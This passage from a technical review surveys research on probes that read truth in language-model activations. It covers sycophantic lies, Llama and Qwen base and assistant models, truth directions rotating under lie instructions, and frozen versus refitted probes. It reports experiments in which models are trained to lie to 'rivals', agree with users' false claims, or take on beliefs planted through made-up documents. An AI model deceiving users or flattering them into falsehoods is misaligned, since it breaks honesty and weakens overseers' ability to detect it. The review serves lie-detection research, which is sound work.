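Whether an answer counts as a lie here depends on the model's earlier answer, not on the facts. If a model first said that Australia's capital was Sydney and then accepted a user's "Canberra", its second answer would count as a lie even though it is true. Such cases do not explain the low scores, because factual probes did just as badly when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had first answered correctly.

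They also built what they call an expectation-inverted set. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true or false statements followed. Because the prompt called for false statements, the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A probe fitted to this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score so far below 0.5 suggests the probe had partly learned literal truth, with the labels reversed.

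### The change between base model and assistant

Ying and colleagues fitted separate probes on each base model and its assistant. The table gives the AUROC of factual probes on sycophantic lies.

| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Probes fitted to sycophantic lies also worked better on factual statements in the base models than in the assistants. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference, because the best layer was the same for both versions of every model and probes worked better in the base models across layers.

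If the probe's scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.74 means that lies and honest answers are on average about 0.91 standard deviations apart along the factual direction. The assistants' AUROCs correspond to separations of 0.43 and 0.32 standard deviations. The separation therefore fell by more than half, but it was already weak in the base models. For comparison, probes in the large assistant exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 on the kind of data they were fitted to, which corresponds to a separation of more than about 2.3 standard deviations.

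The result is less secure in two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In these models, the gap between base model and assistant appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They saw the gap with a penalty of 1, whereas the main experiments used 10⁻⁴. A stronger penalty makes a probe rely more on axes along which activations vary a lot, because using low-variance axes requires large weights.

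The detailed Llama results behind the table also used a penalty of 1. With the weaker penalty, factual probes scored about 0.55 on the large assistant's lies, compared with 0.62 in these results. The two averages may not cover the same statements, but the difference is more than half the size of the apparent effect of post-training. A result this sensitive to how the probe was fitted needs to hold at several settings before it counts as a replication.

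### A cosine that accounts for spread

Ying and colleagues also compared the directions of the probes themselves. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every axis alike, although activations vary a lot along some axes and hardly at all along most. The Mahalanobis cosine between two probe directions a and b corrects for this:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The Mahalanobis distance described earlier uses Σ⁻¹ because it compares activations, whereas this formula compares probe weights.

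Suppose two probes have weights a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), and the activations are uncorrelated across the two axes, with variances of 9 and 1. The ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 1)/(√10 × √10) = 0.8. The probes rank most statements similarly because 90% of the variance lies along the first axis, where their weights agree.

Cases like this are why the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in probe transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained only 56%. The ordinary cosine was near 0 for most pairs of datasets, even for definitional and empirical truth, where a probe fitted to one had an AUROC of 0.99 on the other. In simulations with five data distributions, the Mahalanobis cosine always explained at least 95% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

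This success is less surprising because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe fitted to the test data works well and another probe gives similar scores, the other probe must work too. The measure explains why transfer succeeds or fails, but it is hardly independent of transfer. Ying and colleagues also found that the factual and sycophantic directions were more similar in the base models. If they used the Mahalanobis cosine for this comparison, this finding mostly restates the AUROC result.

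### Were the two models compared on equal terms?

The study, including its appendices, does not specify whether it used the same texts and labels for a base model and its assistant. Because the procedure defines a lie by what a particular model answered, either option could create an apparent change.

Suppose both models read texts made from the assistant's answers, and the lies are the cases in which the assistant gave way to the user. In some of these cases, the expert's opinion may have persuaded the assistant, so its activations would represent the user's answer as probably true and a factual probe would not detect a falsehood. Because the questions were selected only by whether the assistant gave way, the base model may not be persuaded on the same ones. If each model is persuaded on 100 questions but only 40 of these are the same, the base model will still represent the assistant's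 other 60 "lies" as false. Factual probes would then do better in the base model even if both models were equally easy to persuade and encoded lying in the same way.

If each model read its own answers, the lies would come from different questions. The large Llama assistant switched its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it was confident. If a base model also switches its answer on easy questions, where it clearly distinguishes true answers from false ones, factual probes will score higher on its lies because the questions are easier.

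The researchers also do not state which model's covariance they used to compare the directions' similarity before and after post-training. In the example above, suppose post-training lowers the variance along the first axis from 9 to 2 and leaves both probe directions unchanged. If each model uses its own covariance, the Mahalanobis cosine falls from 0.8 to (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If both use the base model's covariance, it stays at 0.8, even though the two probes' scores now agree less. Calculating AUROC requires no covariance, so the AUROC results are better evidence that something changed.

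Running both sets of texts through both models would show whether the gap comes from the models or the questions. If it comes from the models, they should still differ when given the same texts; otherwise, the gap should appear between the two sets of texts within each model.

### General and specific truth directions

To explain why a probe fitted to all the datasets detects the lies that factual probes miss, Ying and colleagues propose that models have some directions that encode truth in general and others that encode it only for one kind of statement or for a few. They tested the idea with concept erasure, which removes information from activations so that a linear probe can no longer use it. Erasing a single direction v of length 1 takes one subtraction:

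h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the component of h = (3, 2) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 2). In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher fits a probe, erases its direction in this way, fits another probe to what is left, and continues.

Ying and colleagues first did this with all their datasets combined and found several perpendicular directions that each worked broadly. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on the logical statements to 100% on examples from a test in which a model may lie about insider trading. They then erased these directions, and others that only some datasets shared, and fitted new probes to each dataset separately. Most of the new probes worked well on their own dataset but performed close to chance on the others.

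A second method, LEACE, removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. After the researchers used it to erase one kind of truth, new probes for that kind did no better than chance. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data, but they now transferred to only some other datasets. Different kinds of truth therefore seem to share some directions but not all.

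Erasure shows that activations contain both broadly useful and narrowly useful information, but it doesn't show that the model has a general concept of truth. If one kind of truth lies along the first axis and another along the second, a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both, even though they share no direction. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions could be such combinations. The narrow directions could also reflect how the datasets were made. For example, Gemini produced some false statements by adding "not", so a direction that seems to encode truth in one dataset may partly detect that word.

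### Does the model use these directions?

To test whether the directions affect answers, the researchers steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. When the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the effects grew to about +0.10 and −0.11. The directions that raised the difference mostly did so by making the wrong answer less likely, with little change to the probability of the correct one.

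Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for detecting lies but not for changing behaviour. Their effects are too small to establish this, and they describe no comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much any disturbance changes the answers. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference more than the general direction did, but the questions contained no user opinion, so this does not show how it would affect a model under pressure to agree. Du and colleagues obtained much larger effects by steering TRUE and FALSE verdicts, so the task may matter as much as the direction.

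### Sycophancy is more than one behaviour

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and models represent at least some of them differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three: agreeing with a false claim when the model knows the right answer, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering the model towards agreeing with false claims changed how often it did so by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the other two behaviours by about one point at most.

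The difference between the directions for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one may simply be a truth direction, since the two cases differ in whether the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how these directions relate to honesty. Their model almost never agreed with a false claim without steering, so someone must have written the sycophantic examples for it. A model may represent such text as false in a way that it doesn't represent an answer it chose under pressure. Ying and colleagues used answers the model had produced itself, which is therefore an advantage for studying honesty.

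*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguished giving way on a fact from giving way on an opinion. In both cases, the user pushed back after the assistant had corrected them or taken a neutral position. The table gives the AUROC of probes fitted to each kind.

| Probe and test data | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
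|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Both models are assistants, so the study does not show whether post-training caused the difference. The low cosine in Llama also makes that model's result on lying harder to interpret. If a probe for one kind of sycophancy barely detects another kind in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the poor transfer from factual statements to sycophantic answers may occur because this model's directions are narrow in general, not because it represents sycophancy and dishonesty in especially separate ways.

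Poor transfer can also come from the prompt. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish kinds of sycophancy that produced very similar outputs. The probes at first transferred poorly between sycophancy caused by a persona prompt and sycophancy caused by the situation. This was partly because the persona shifted activations by a constant amount, and accuracy reached 81.7% after the researchers removed that shift. A shift like this would lower the AUROC scores that Ying and colleagues report if it affected only the lies, but not if it affected every example equally.

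### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that sycophancy and lying use the same parts of a model. Pandey measured the contribution of each attention head, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the heads that responded most to a user's false belief were also among those that responded most to ordinary false statements. Silencing the shared heads in a small Gemma model raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy at judging facts.

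Probes also transferred better in Pandey's study than in the one by Ying and colleagues. Probes fitted to sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey argues that the earlier probes failed because they picked up details specific to each task, and that these transferred because they used simpler directions based on differences in means. But according to Pandey's appendix, the probes that transferred were logistic regressions on whole activations, the same general kind that Ying and colleagues used.

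A difference in labels is a more likely explanation. Pandey compared prompts where the user stated a wrong answer with prompts where the user stated a right one, and recorded the activation before the model replied. This contrast is close to ordinary truth and falsehood, so some overlap is expected. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's reply and checked whether it differed from the model's earlier answer. A model could represent the user's claim as false when reading it but no longer do so when repeating it.

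Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant, the user's opinion begins to affect the last token of the prompt around layer 12, and the model starts retrieving an answer at layer 17. Probes on the attention heads that retrieve the answer detected the correct one when the prompt contained no opinion, but detected the user's wrong answer when the prompt included it. A factual probe on the reply might therefore find little sign of falsehood, although the correct answer could still be present elsewhere in the model.

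Pandey also tested whether further training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods, and included a control, which the comparison of base models and assistants lacks. DPO on preferences against sycophancy cut the rate of sycophancy from 28% to 2% in a Mistral assistant and from 52% to 28% in the small Gemma assistant. The AUROC of sycophancy probes on false statements changed by at most 0.026. A control run on the same prompts with shuffled preferences changed it by at most 0.002. So behaviour can change a lot without a large change in how sycophancy data relate to false-statement data. However, the experiment started from assistants and trained only small add-on weights, so it does not rule out a larger change during the original post-training.

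### How this fits with a stable truth direction

Du and colleagues, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base model and assistant, found that the direction for simple factual truth works equally well before and after post-training. The two results are compatible if post-training leaves that direction in place but rotates the direction separating sycophantic from honest answers away from it.

In a two-axis example, factual truth lies along the first axis in both models, and the standard deviation along each axis is 1. Sycophantic and honest answers differ on average by (0.91, 2.10) in the base model and (0.32, 2.30) in the assistant. A factual probe's AUROC on the sycophantic lies therefore falls from 0.74 to 0.59, as in the real models, while its accuracy on simple statements stays the same. A probe refitted to those lies has an AUROC of about 0.95 in both models.

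Nobody has shown that this happened. Ying and colleagues refitted every probe, so the lower score could come from a change in the sycophantic answers or from a change in the factual probe, which may pick up different incidental features in the assistant. Applying the base model's factual probe to the assistant's activations without refitting it would distinguish the two. A score of about 0.59 on the assistant's lies would mean that the sycophantic answers changed, while a score of about 0.74 would mean that the refitted probe is responsible.

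Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation may explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. Their test is not well suited to that claim, because it puts the user's opinion in the same prompt as the question. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in that position, and that the main change after post-training is that models drop an answer when the user objects. The explanation would be more convincing if the separation were larger in assistants that give in to users more often, or if undoing it made an assistant less sycophantic.

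## Is the probe reading truth or the answer the model is expected to give?

Researchers name a probe after the labels they fit it to, but another property may match those labels equally well. When a prompt asks for a fact, the true answer is also the one the model is expected to give, so a probe fitted only to such prompts could be detecting either truth or expectedness. Ying and colleagues' factual probes have this problem, because a true statement was also the expected reply to "Please tell me a fact."

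### Two labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines the ambiguity with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also sets a new letter code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe cannot succeed by reading which letter comes next. The probe reads the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

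If a researcher fits the probe only to conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are the same in every example, so fitting to either one produces the same probe. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on new ally conversations can't show which of the two it reads, because they match there too.

In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites. Suppose the probe gives these scores to four of them:

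| Conversation | True value | Expected answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The AUROC for truth compares A and B with C and D. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order (B above C), so the AUROC is 0.25. The AUROC for the expected answer uses the same pairs with the right order reversed, so three are correct and the AUROC is 0.75. Any pair that is correct under one label is wrong under the other, and a tie counts as half under both, so the two AUROCs always add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.02 for truth scores 0.98 for the expected answer, so the low score alone is no evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

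Labels can also agree most of the time without agreeing always. Researchers often fit lie detectors by contrasting prompts that tell a model to be honest with prompts that tell it to lie, and such a probe may read the instruction instead of the lie. If half the prompts carry each instruction, the two labels agree on a share of the examples equal to

γ = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

where d₁ is how often the model lies when told to be honest and d₂ how often it lies when told to lie. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant talking to rivals, these rates were 0.118 and 0.688, so γ was 0.785. A Gemma assistant obeyed both instructions every time, which makes γ equal to 1. A researcher can calculate γ before fitting any probe, and only the examples on which the labels disagree can show which label the probe follows.

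### A model trained to answer rivals falsely

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play the game. The trained model gave rivals a false answer every time and almost always told allies the truth. At the final layer, a probe fitted only to ally conversations averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival conversations across three training runs. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation, with the true value as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

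The ally-only probe worked in earlier layers. In one run, its AUROC fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and was 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. A researcher could report perfect detection or complete reversal, depending on which layer they chose. The model always gave rivals the expected answer, so the experiment does not establish whether the late-layer probe tracked what the prompt called for or what the model was about to say.

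A probe fitted on aliased labels doesn't always reverse. A Llama and a Mistral model trained on the same game both learned to give rivals one fixed answer, whatever the true value was. Probes fitted only on their ally conversations still ranked rival conversations mostly by truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The fitting labels were just as ambiguous as in Gemma, so no one could have predicted from them whether each probe would reverse.

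The probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had about 700 examples, while the ally-only probe had about 350. More ally conversations would probably not have closed the gap in scores, because a probe with too little data tends to score near 0.5, and the ally-only probe ranked almost every pair in reverse. But without a comparison using equal numbers of examples, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

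A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret value. The successful probe may be reading a copy that the model has carried forward, which would be little evidence of what the model believes. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing the numbers of items in two queues. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 of a Gemma assistant and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated value by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. However, in a repeat of this test the assistant lied to rivals only 55% of the time, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably in this version failed. The near-zero AUROC therefore comes only from models whose prompts stated the value.

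### What frozen and refitted probes each reveal

Refitting a probe can create differences even when the model has not changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant 15 differently worded instructions about misleading rivals. The researcher fitted an ally-only probe under one wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14, then fitted a new ally-only probe for each of the 14. On rival conversations, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

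Under one wording, both probes classified every ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. A researcher who looked only at refitted probes would have concluded that this wording reversed the model's encoding of truth. A difference in behaviour probably doesn't explain the refitted probe's low score, because under another wording the model lied at almost the same rate (80.3% against 80.5%) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

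A frozen probe can fail even when a refitted one succeeds. When the researcher applied a probe fitted to stated values to the version with the queues, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, but a refitted probe reached 1.000. Using both frozen and refitted probes narrows down the explanation for a change between two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training).

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanations |
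|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old direction still separates true from false |
| Fails | Works | The information lies along a different direction, or the new probe reads another label that matches truth |
| Works | Fails | The new probe learned the wrong label or had too few examples |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

A probe counts as working only if it succeeds on examples where the truth and the expected answer differ. Otherwise, two probes that read the expected answer would look like evidence of a stable truth direction.

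In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) report frozen-probe results for many checkpoints. They wanted to change what models believe by training them on made-up documents, here about a fictional AI assistant with unusual habits. They either fine-tuned a post-trained model directly or used a method they call grafting, in which they fine-tuned the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model. They fitted truth probes to the original post-trained model using 1,600 plain-text statements, then applied the probes unchanged to the altered models. The table gives the probes' AUROC on ordinary true and false statements, averaged over four sets of documents.

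| Model and prompt | Original | Fine-tuned directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion, plain text | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, chat without a system prompt | 0.978 | 0.899 | 0.949 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, plain text | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, chat without a system prompt | 0.982 | 0.939 | 0.979 |

The original models' perfect scores overstate how well the probes work, probably because the test reused statements that had been used to fit them. On subjects left out of the fitting, the probes averaged 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama. Part of the drop after fine-tuning may therefore occur because the probes no longer fit particular statements as closely.

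The same probes also scored claims that something exists. These claims were about real entities such as penicillin, famous fictional ones, and names the researchers had invented. In Qwen, the AUROC for separating real from unreal entities was 0.84 before fine-tuning, 0.65 after direct fine-tuning and 0.75 after grafting. If the scores follow bell curves, direct fine-tuning reduced the separation by about 62%, compared with about 37% for ordinary statements in the chat format. The training therefore seems to have affected claims about existence more than truth in general. Qwen's answers changed in the same way. Before fine-tuning, it gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. After direct fine-tuning, the average across versions trained on different sets of these documents was 55%. In Llama, the probe's AUROC on entities fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

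Nutter and colleagues did not fit new probes to the altered models, so these results don't show whether the representation moved or weakened.

### Detecting which model produced an activation

A different confusion arises when the "honest" examples come from one fine-tuned model and the "dishonest" ones from another. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the two copies' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. In the original models, the best probes for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers reached only 0.73 to 0.84.

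Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two control copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell the control copies apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Each fine-tuning run evidently leaves a distinct pattern in the activations, so a probe that separates two fine-tuned copies doesn't by itself show that the fine-tuning created a strong representation of dishonesty.

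Such a fingerprint can be tiny but easy to detect, because an activation has so many entries. Suppose two copies of a model differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 entries, and the entries vary independently. The two sets of activations are then 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of almost 1. Real entries are correlated, so the true figure would be different, but near-perfect separation is still weak evidence of a large or meaningful change.

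Zolfaghari argues that the honesty direction is largely separate from the fingerprint, because the average cosine between the two was below 0.05 in every model. This argument is weak because there is no reason to expect the fingerprint that separates the two control copies to resemble the one that separates the honest and dishonest copies. The cosine would probably be low even if the honesty probe detected only which copy it was applied to.

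In four of the five models, the probes transferred almost perfectly to exam questions on other subjects, but on reworded versions of the original questions, their AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the questions, but this is hard to reconcile with the probes' success on different questions. Whatever the explanation, a probe that fails on reworded questions is not a usable measure of honesty.

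The simplest remedy is to have both models read the same true and false answers and to fit each probe within one model. The model's fingerprint then appears equally in the activations for true and false answers, so it cannot help the probe tell them apart. Subtracting each model's average activation is less thorough because it removes only the part of the fingerprint that is the same for every statement.

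### Context can reverse a truth direction

The wording around a statement can nearly reverse the truth direction without changing the model's weights. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant whether statements were true or false, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with an instruction to lie. At every layer, they computed a truth direction for each condition as a difference in means. The two directions were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated, perpendicular in the middle layers, and nearly opposite in the later ones.

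The researchers measured the rotation by the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The largest possible drop is 2. Over 148 ways of telling the model to lie, the drop averaged 1.447, and shuffling the true and false labels almost never produced one as large.

Ambiguous labels offer a simple explanation for the apparent reversal. Close to the output, the activation has to encode the next word, and lying swaps TRUE and FALSE. A direction that tracks the next word would then appear to reverse when the researcher labels the activations by truth. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found a similar drop, 1.402, when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or the right from another person's viewpoint, a task unrelated to honesty.

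They also report rotation when a system prompt told the model to agree with a user who held a wrong opinion. The average drop was 1.162, but shuffled labels gave a drop at least that large about 63% of the time, which makes this poor evidence that sycophancy rotates the truth direction. The measure uses the most extreme pair of layers, so it can be large even for directions that are mostly noise.

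Milder changes in wording seem to matter less. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions in the same Llama assistant, breaking each activation into learned features and averaging these for each instruction. The averages for truthful and neutral instructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer, while the deceptive instruction caused a much larger shift that peaked between about layers 10 and 16.

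Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves its factual knowledge when told to lie, because probes could predict its answer under all three instructions. Their labels don't support this. When told to deceive, Llama answered only about 10% of simple affirmative statements correctly, so its answers were nearly always the opposite of the truth. A probe fitted to those answers is therefore almost the same as a probe fitted to the truth with its sign reversed. Long and colleagues also fitted a separate probe for each instruction, so their results don't show that one direction works under all three.

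Context can change a model's truth direction even when nobody tells the model to lie. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between truth directions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, in four assistants with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The angle was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers and never reached 0. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it.

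The difference between the two kinds of passage is more informative than the fact that the average angle is not 0. Adarsh and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each statement and averaged the angles, which cannot be negative, so any variation specific to a statement keeps the average above 0. Adding a passage also usually moved true and false answers further apart. In Llama's final layer, the squared distance between them grew by 18% on average for a set of geographical claims. Someone who gave the passage only to the assistant could mistake that growth for an effect of post-training.

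### Matching prompts and chat templates

Changing the prompt can produce differences in activations as large as those researchers attribute to training. With the 15 instructions about misleading rivals, CKA between activations under the reference wording and under another wording fell to between 0.57 and 0.97 by layer 28, even though the weights were the same. Comparing two models using a different prompt for each could therefore give a CKA of 0.57 even if training had changed nothing.

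Using a chat template for only one of the two models causes the same problem. In Nutter and colleagues' results, AUROC is 1.000 for the original Qwen model on plain text and 0.899 for the fine-tuned model in the chat format, a fall of 0.101. The fall is only about 0.02 when both models get plain text, and 0.079 when both get the chat format.

The size of the training effect depends on the format, so neither 0.02 nor 0.079 is the single correct figure. The chat format is closer to how people use an assistant, but a base model may have seen few chat templates, so its activations in that format may be unusual. Testing both models in both formats takes four measurements and shows whether a conclusion depends on the format.

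The token position also has to match. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that the text marking the start of the assistant's turn is several tokens long in Llama's template and shorter in Gemma's, so the third token from the end has a different role in each. Adding a template to only one of two otherwise identical prompts causes a similar mismatch, because the last position moves from the end of the statement to the start of the assistant's turn. It is safer to choose positions by role, such as the last token of the statement or the last token before the answer.

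If every prompt calls for a true answer, researchers can't tell whether the probe is reading truth or the expected answer, even if they use the same positions and templates for both models. Both models also need prompts for which the expected answer is false. A base model may not follow an instruction to lie, but a few example questions with false answers could set up the same expectation. Researchers can then fit one probe to both kinds of prompt in the base model and test it on both kinds in the assistant.

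## Does training change what the model represents or how it turns that into an answer?

When post-training makes a model's answers less truthful, it may have weakened the model's representation of truth or changed how the model turns that representation into an answer. To tell these apart, researchers can score a probe and the model's own answers on the same questions before and after training. If only the score for the answers changes, training more likely changed how the model uses the representation.

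### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy is a poor score for this comparison, because it mixes how well the answers separate true statements from false ones with any general preference for one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of true statements that the model calls true, and F the share of false statements that it calls true. The function z is the inverse of Φ, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are then

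d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is 0 when the model treats true and false statements alike, and negative when it is more likely to call the false ones true. The criterion is 0 when there is no bias and positive when the model favours "false".

Suppose a model's score for a statement is the log-probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and it answers TRUE when the score is above 0. True statements score 1 on average and false ones −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then H is 84%, F is 16%, d′ is 2 and c is 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the model calls only 2% of the true statements true and almost none of the false ones. Accuracy falls from 84% to 51%, but d′ is still 2, while c rises to 3. The model has become biased toward answering FALSE, and adding 3 to every score would restore its accuracy.

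If training instead moves both averages to 0, accuracy falls to 50%, almost the same as before. But d′ is now 0, and shifting the scores can't raise accuracy because they no longer carry the information.

When researchers have the scores themselves, they can calculate d′ from AUROC, as √2 · z(AUROC).

### Probes and answers in six models

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used d′ to compare six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. In the main task, the models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Both versions of each model received the same plain-text prompt.

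Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' answers was mostly near 0 and often negative. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average fall was similar across three wordings of the prompt, at 0.29, but d′ fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

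The gap between probes and answers is weak evidence that the models represented the texts as human-written or AI-written. The probes were trained on texts labelled by source, whereas the models had to rely on what they had already learned about AI writing. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better. A probe fitted to the newspaper articles ranked the chat messages in reverse. The activations may therefore have contained differences in style without linking them to AI in general. When Laubrock put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, sensitivity to the chat messages rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests, so part of the problem was apparently that the models had not linked each style to the correct label.

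In a second task, which is closer to honesty, the models judged 748 pairs of negated statements. One pair was "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true, and "The city of Bokaro is not in India", which is false. The highest possible d′ with this many pairs is 4.54.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after SFT | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
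| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7 billion | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" almost every time, with c at 2.6 and 3.0, so both would have had an accuracy of about 50%. But they differed in sensitivity. OLMo 2's scores ranked the statements weakly in the right order, while Apertus's tended to rank them in reverse, which a bias towards "False" cannot cause. SFT fixed both models' answers. The Gemma results are less certain because the base models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False".

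Laubrock concludes from the perfect probe scores that the base models had combined each fact with its negation but did not use the result. The scores don't establish this, because every statement in the set contains "not" and is therefore true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe could succeed by detecting a match and reversing the label, even if the model had ignored "not". A probe fitted only to conversations with allies has the same ambiguity.

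Another of Laubrock's tests suggests that SFT may have changed what the models represented, as well as how they used it. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, probes fitted to statements without "not" had a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 on negated statements, so they seem to have detected whether the terms matched and missed the negation. After SFT, probes fitted the same way scored 0.69 and 3.05. A single probe fitted to statements with and without "not" would better test whether the base models represented the truth of both.

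### Swapping layers and activations between models

Laubrock used two interventions to find where the repair takes place. Both rely on the coordinates that a base model shares with its SFT version. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other:

1. Run the prompt through the first ℓ layers of the base model.
2. Pass the activations unchanged to layer ℓ + 1 of the SFT model, and let it finish the calculation.
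3. Measure the d′ of the answers, then repeat with other values of ℓ.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with the SFT model at the bottom and the base model on top.

The Apertus hybrid still judged the negated statements perfectly when its first 8 layers came from the base model. Its d′ fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94 with 16, about the level of the base model. Replacing the base model's first 12 layers with SFT layers was enough to fix its judgments completely. The weights responsible for the improvement are therefore mainly in layers 9 to 12. In OLMo 2, they are somewhere in layers 9 to 16.

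Stitching replaces the activations at every position in the prompt. Activation patching replaces them only at chosen positions, which helps to separate a change in how the model represents the statement from a change in later processing:

1. Run the SFT model on a prompt and save its activations after one layer.
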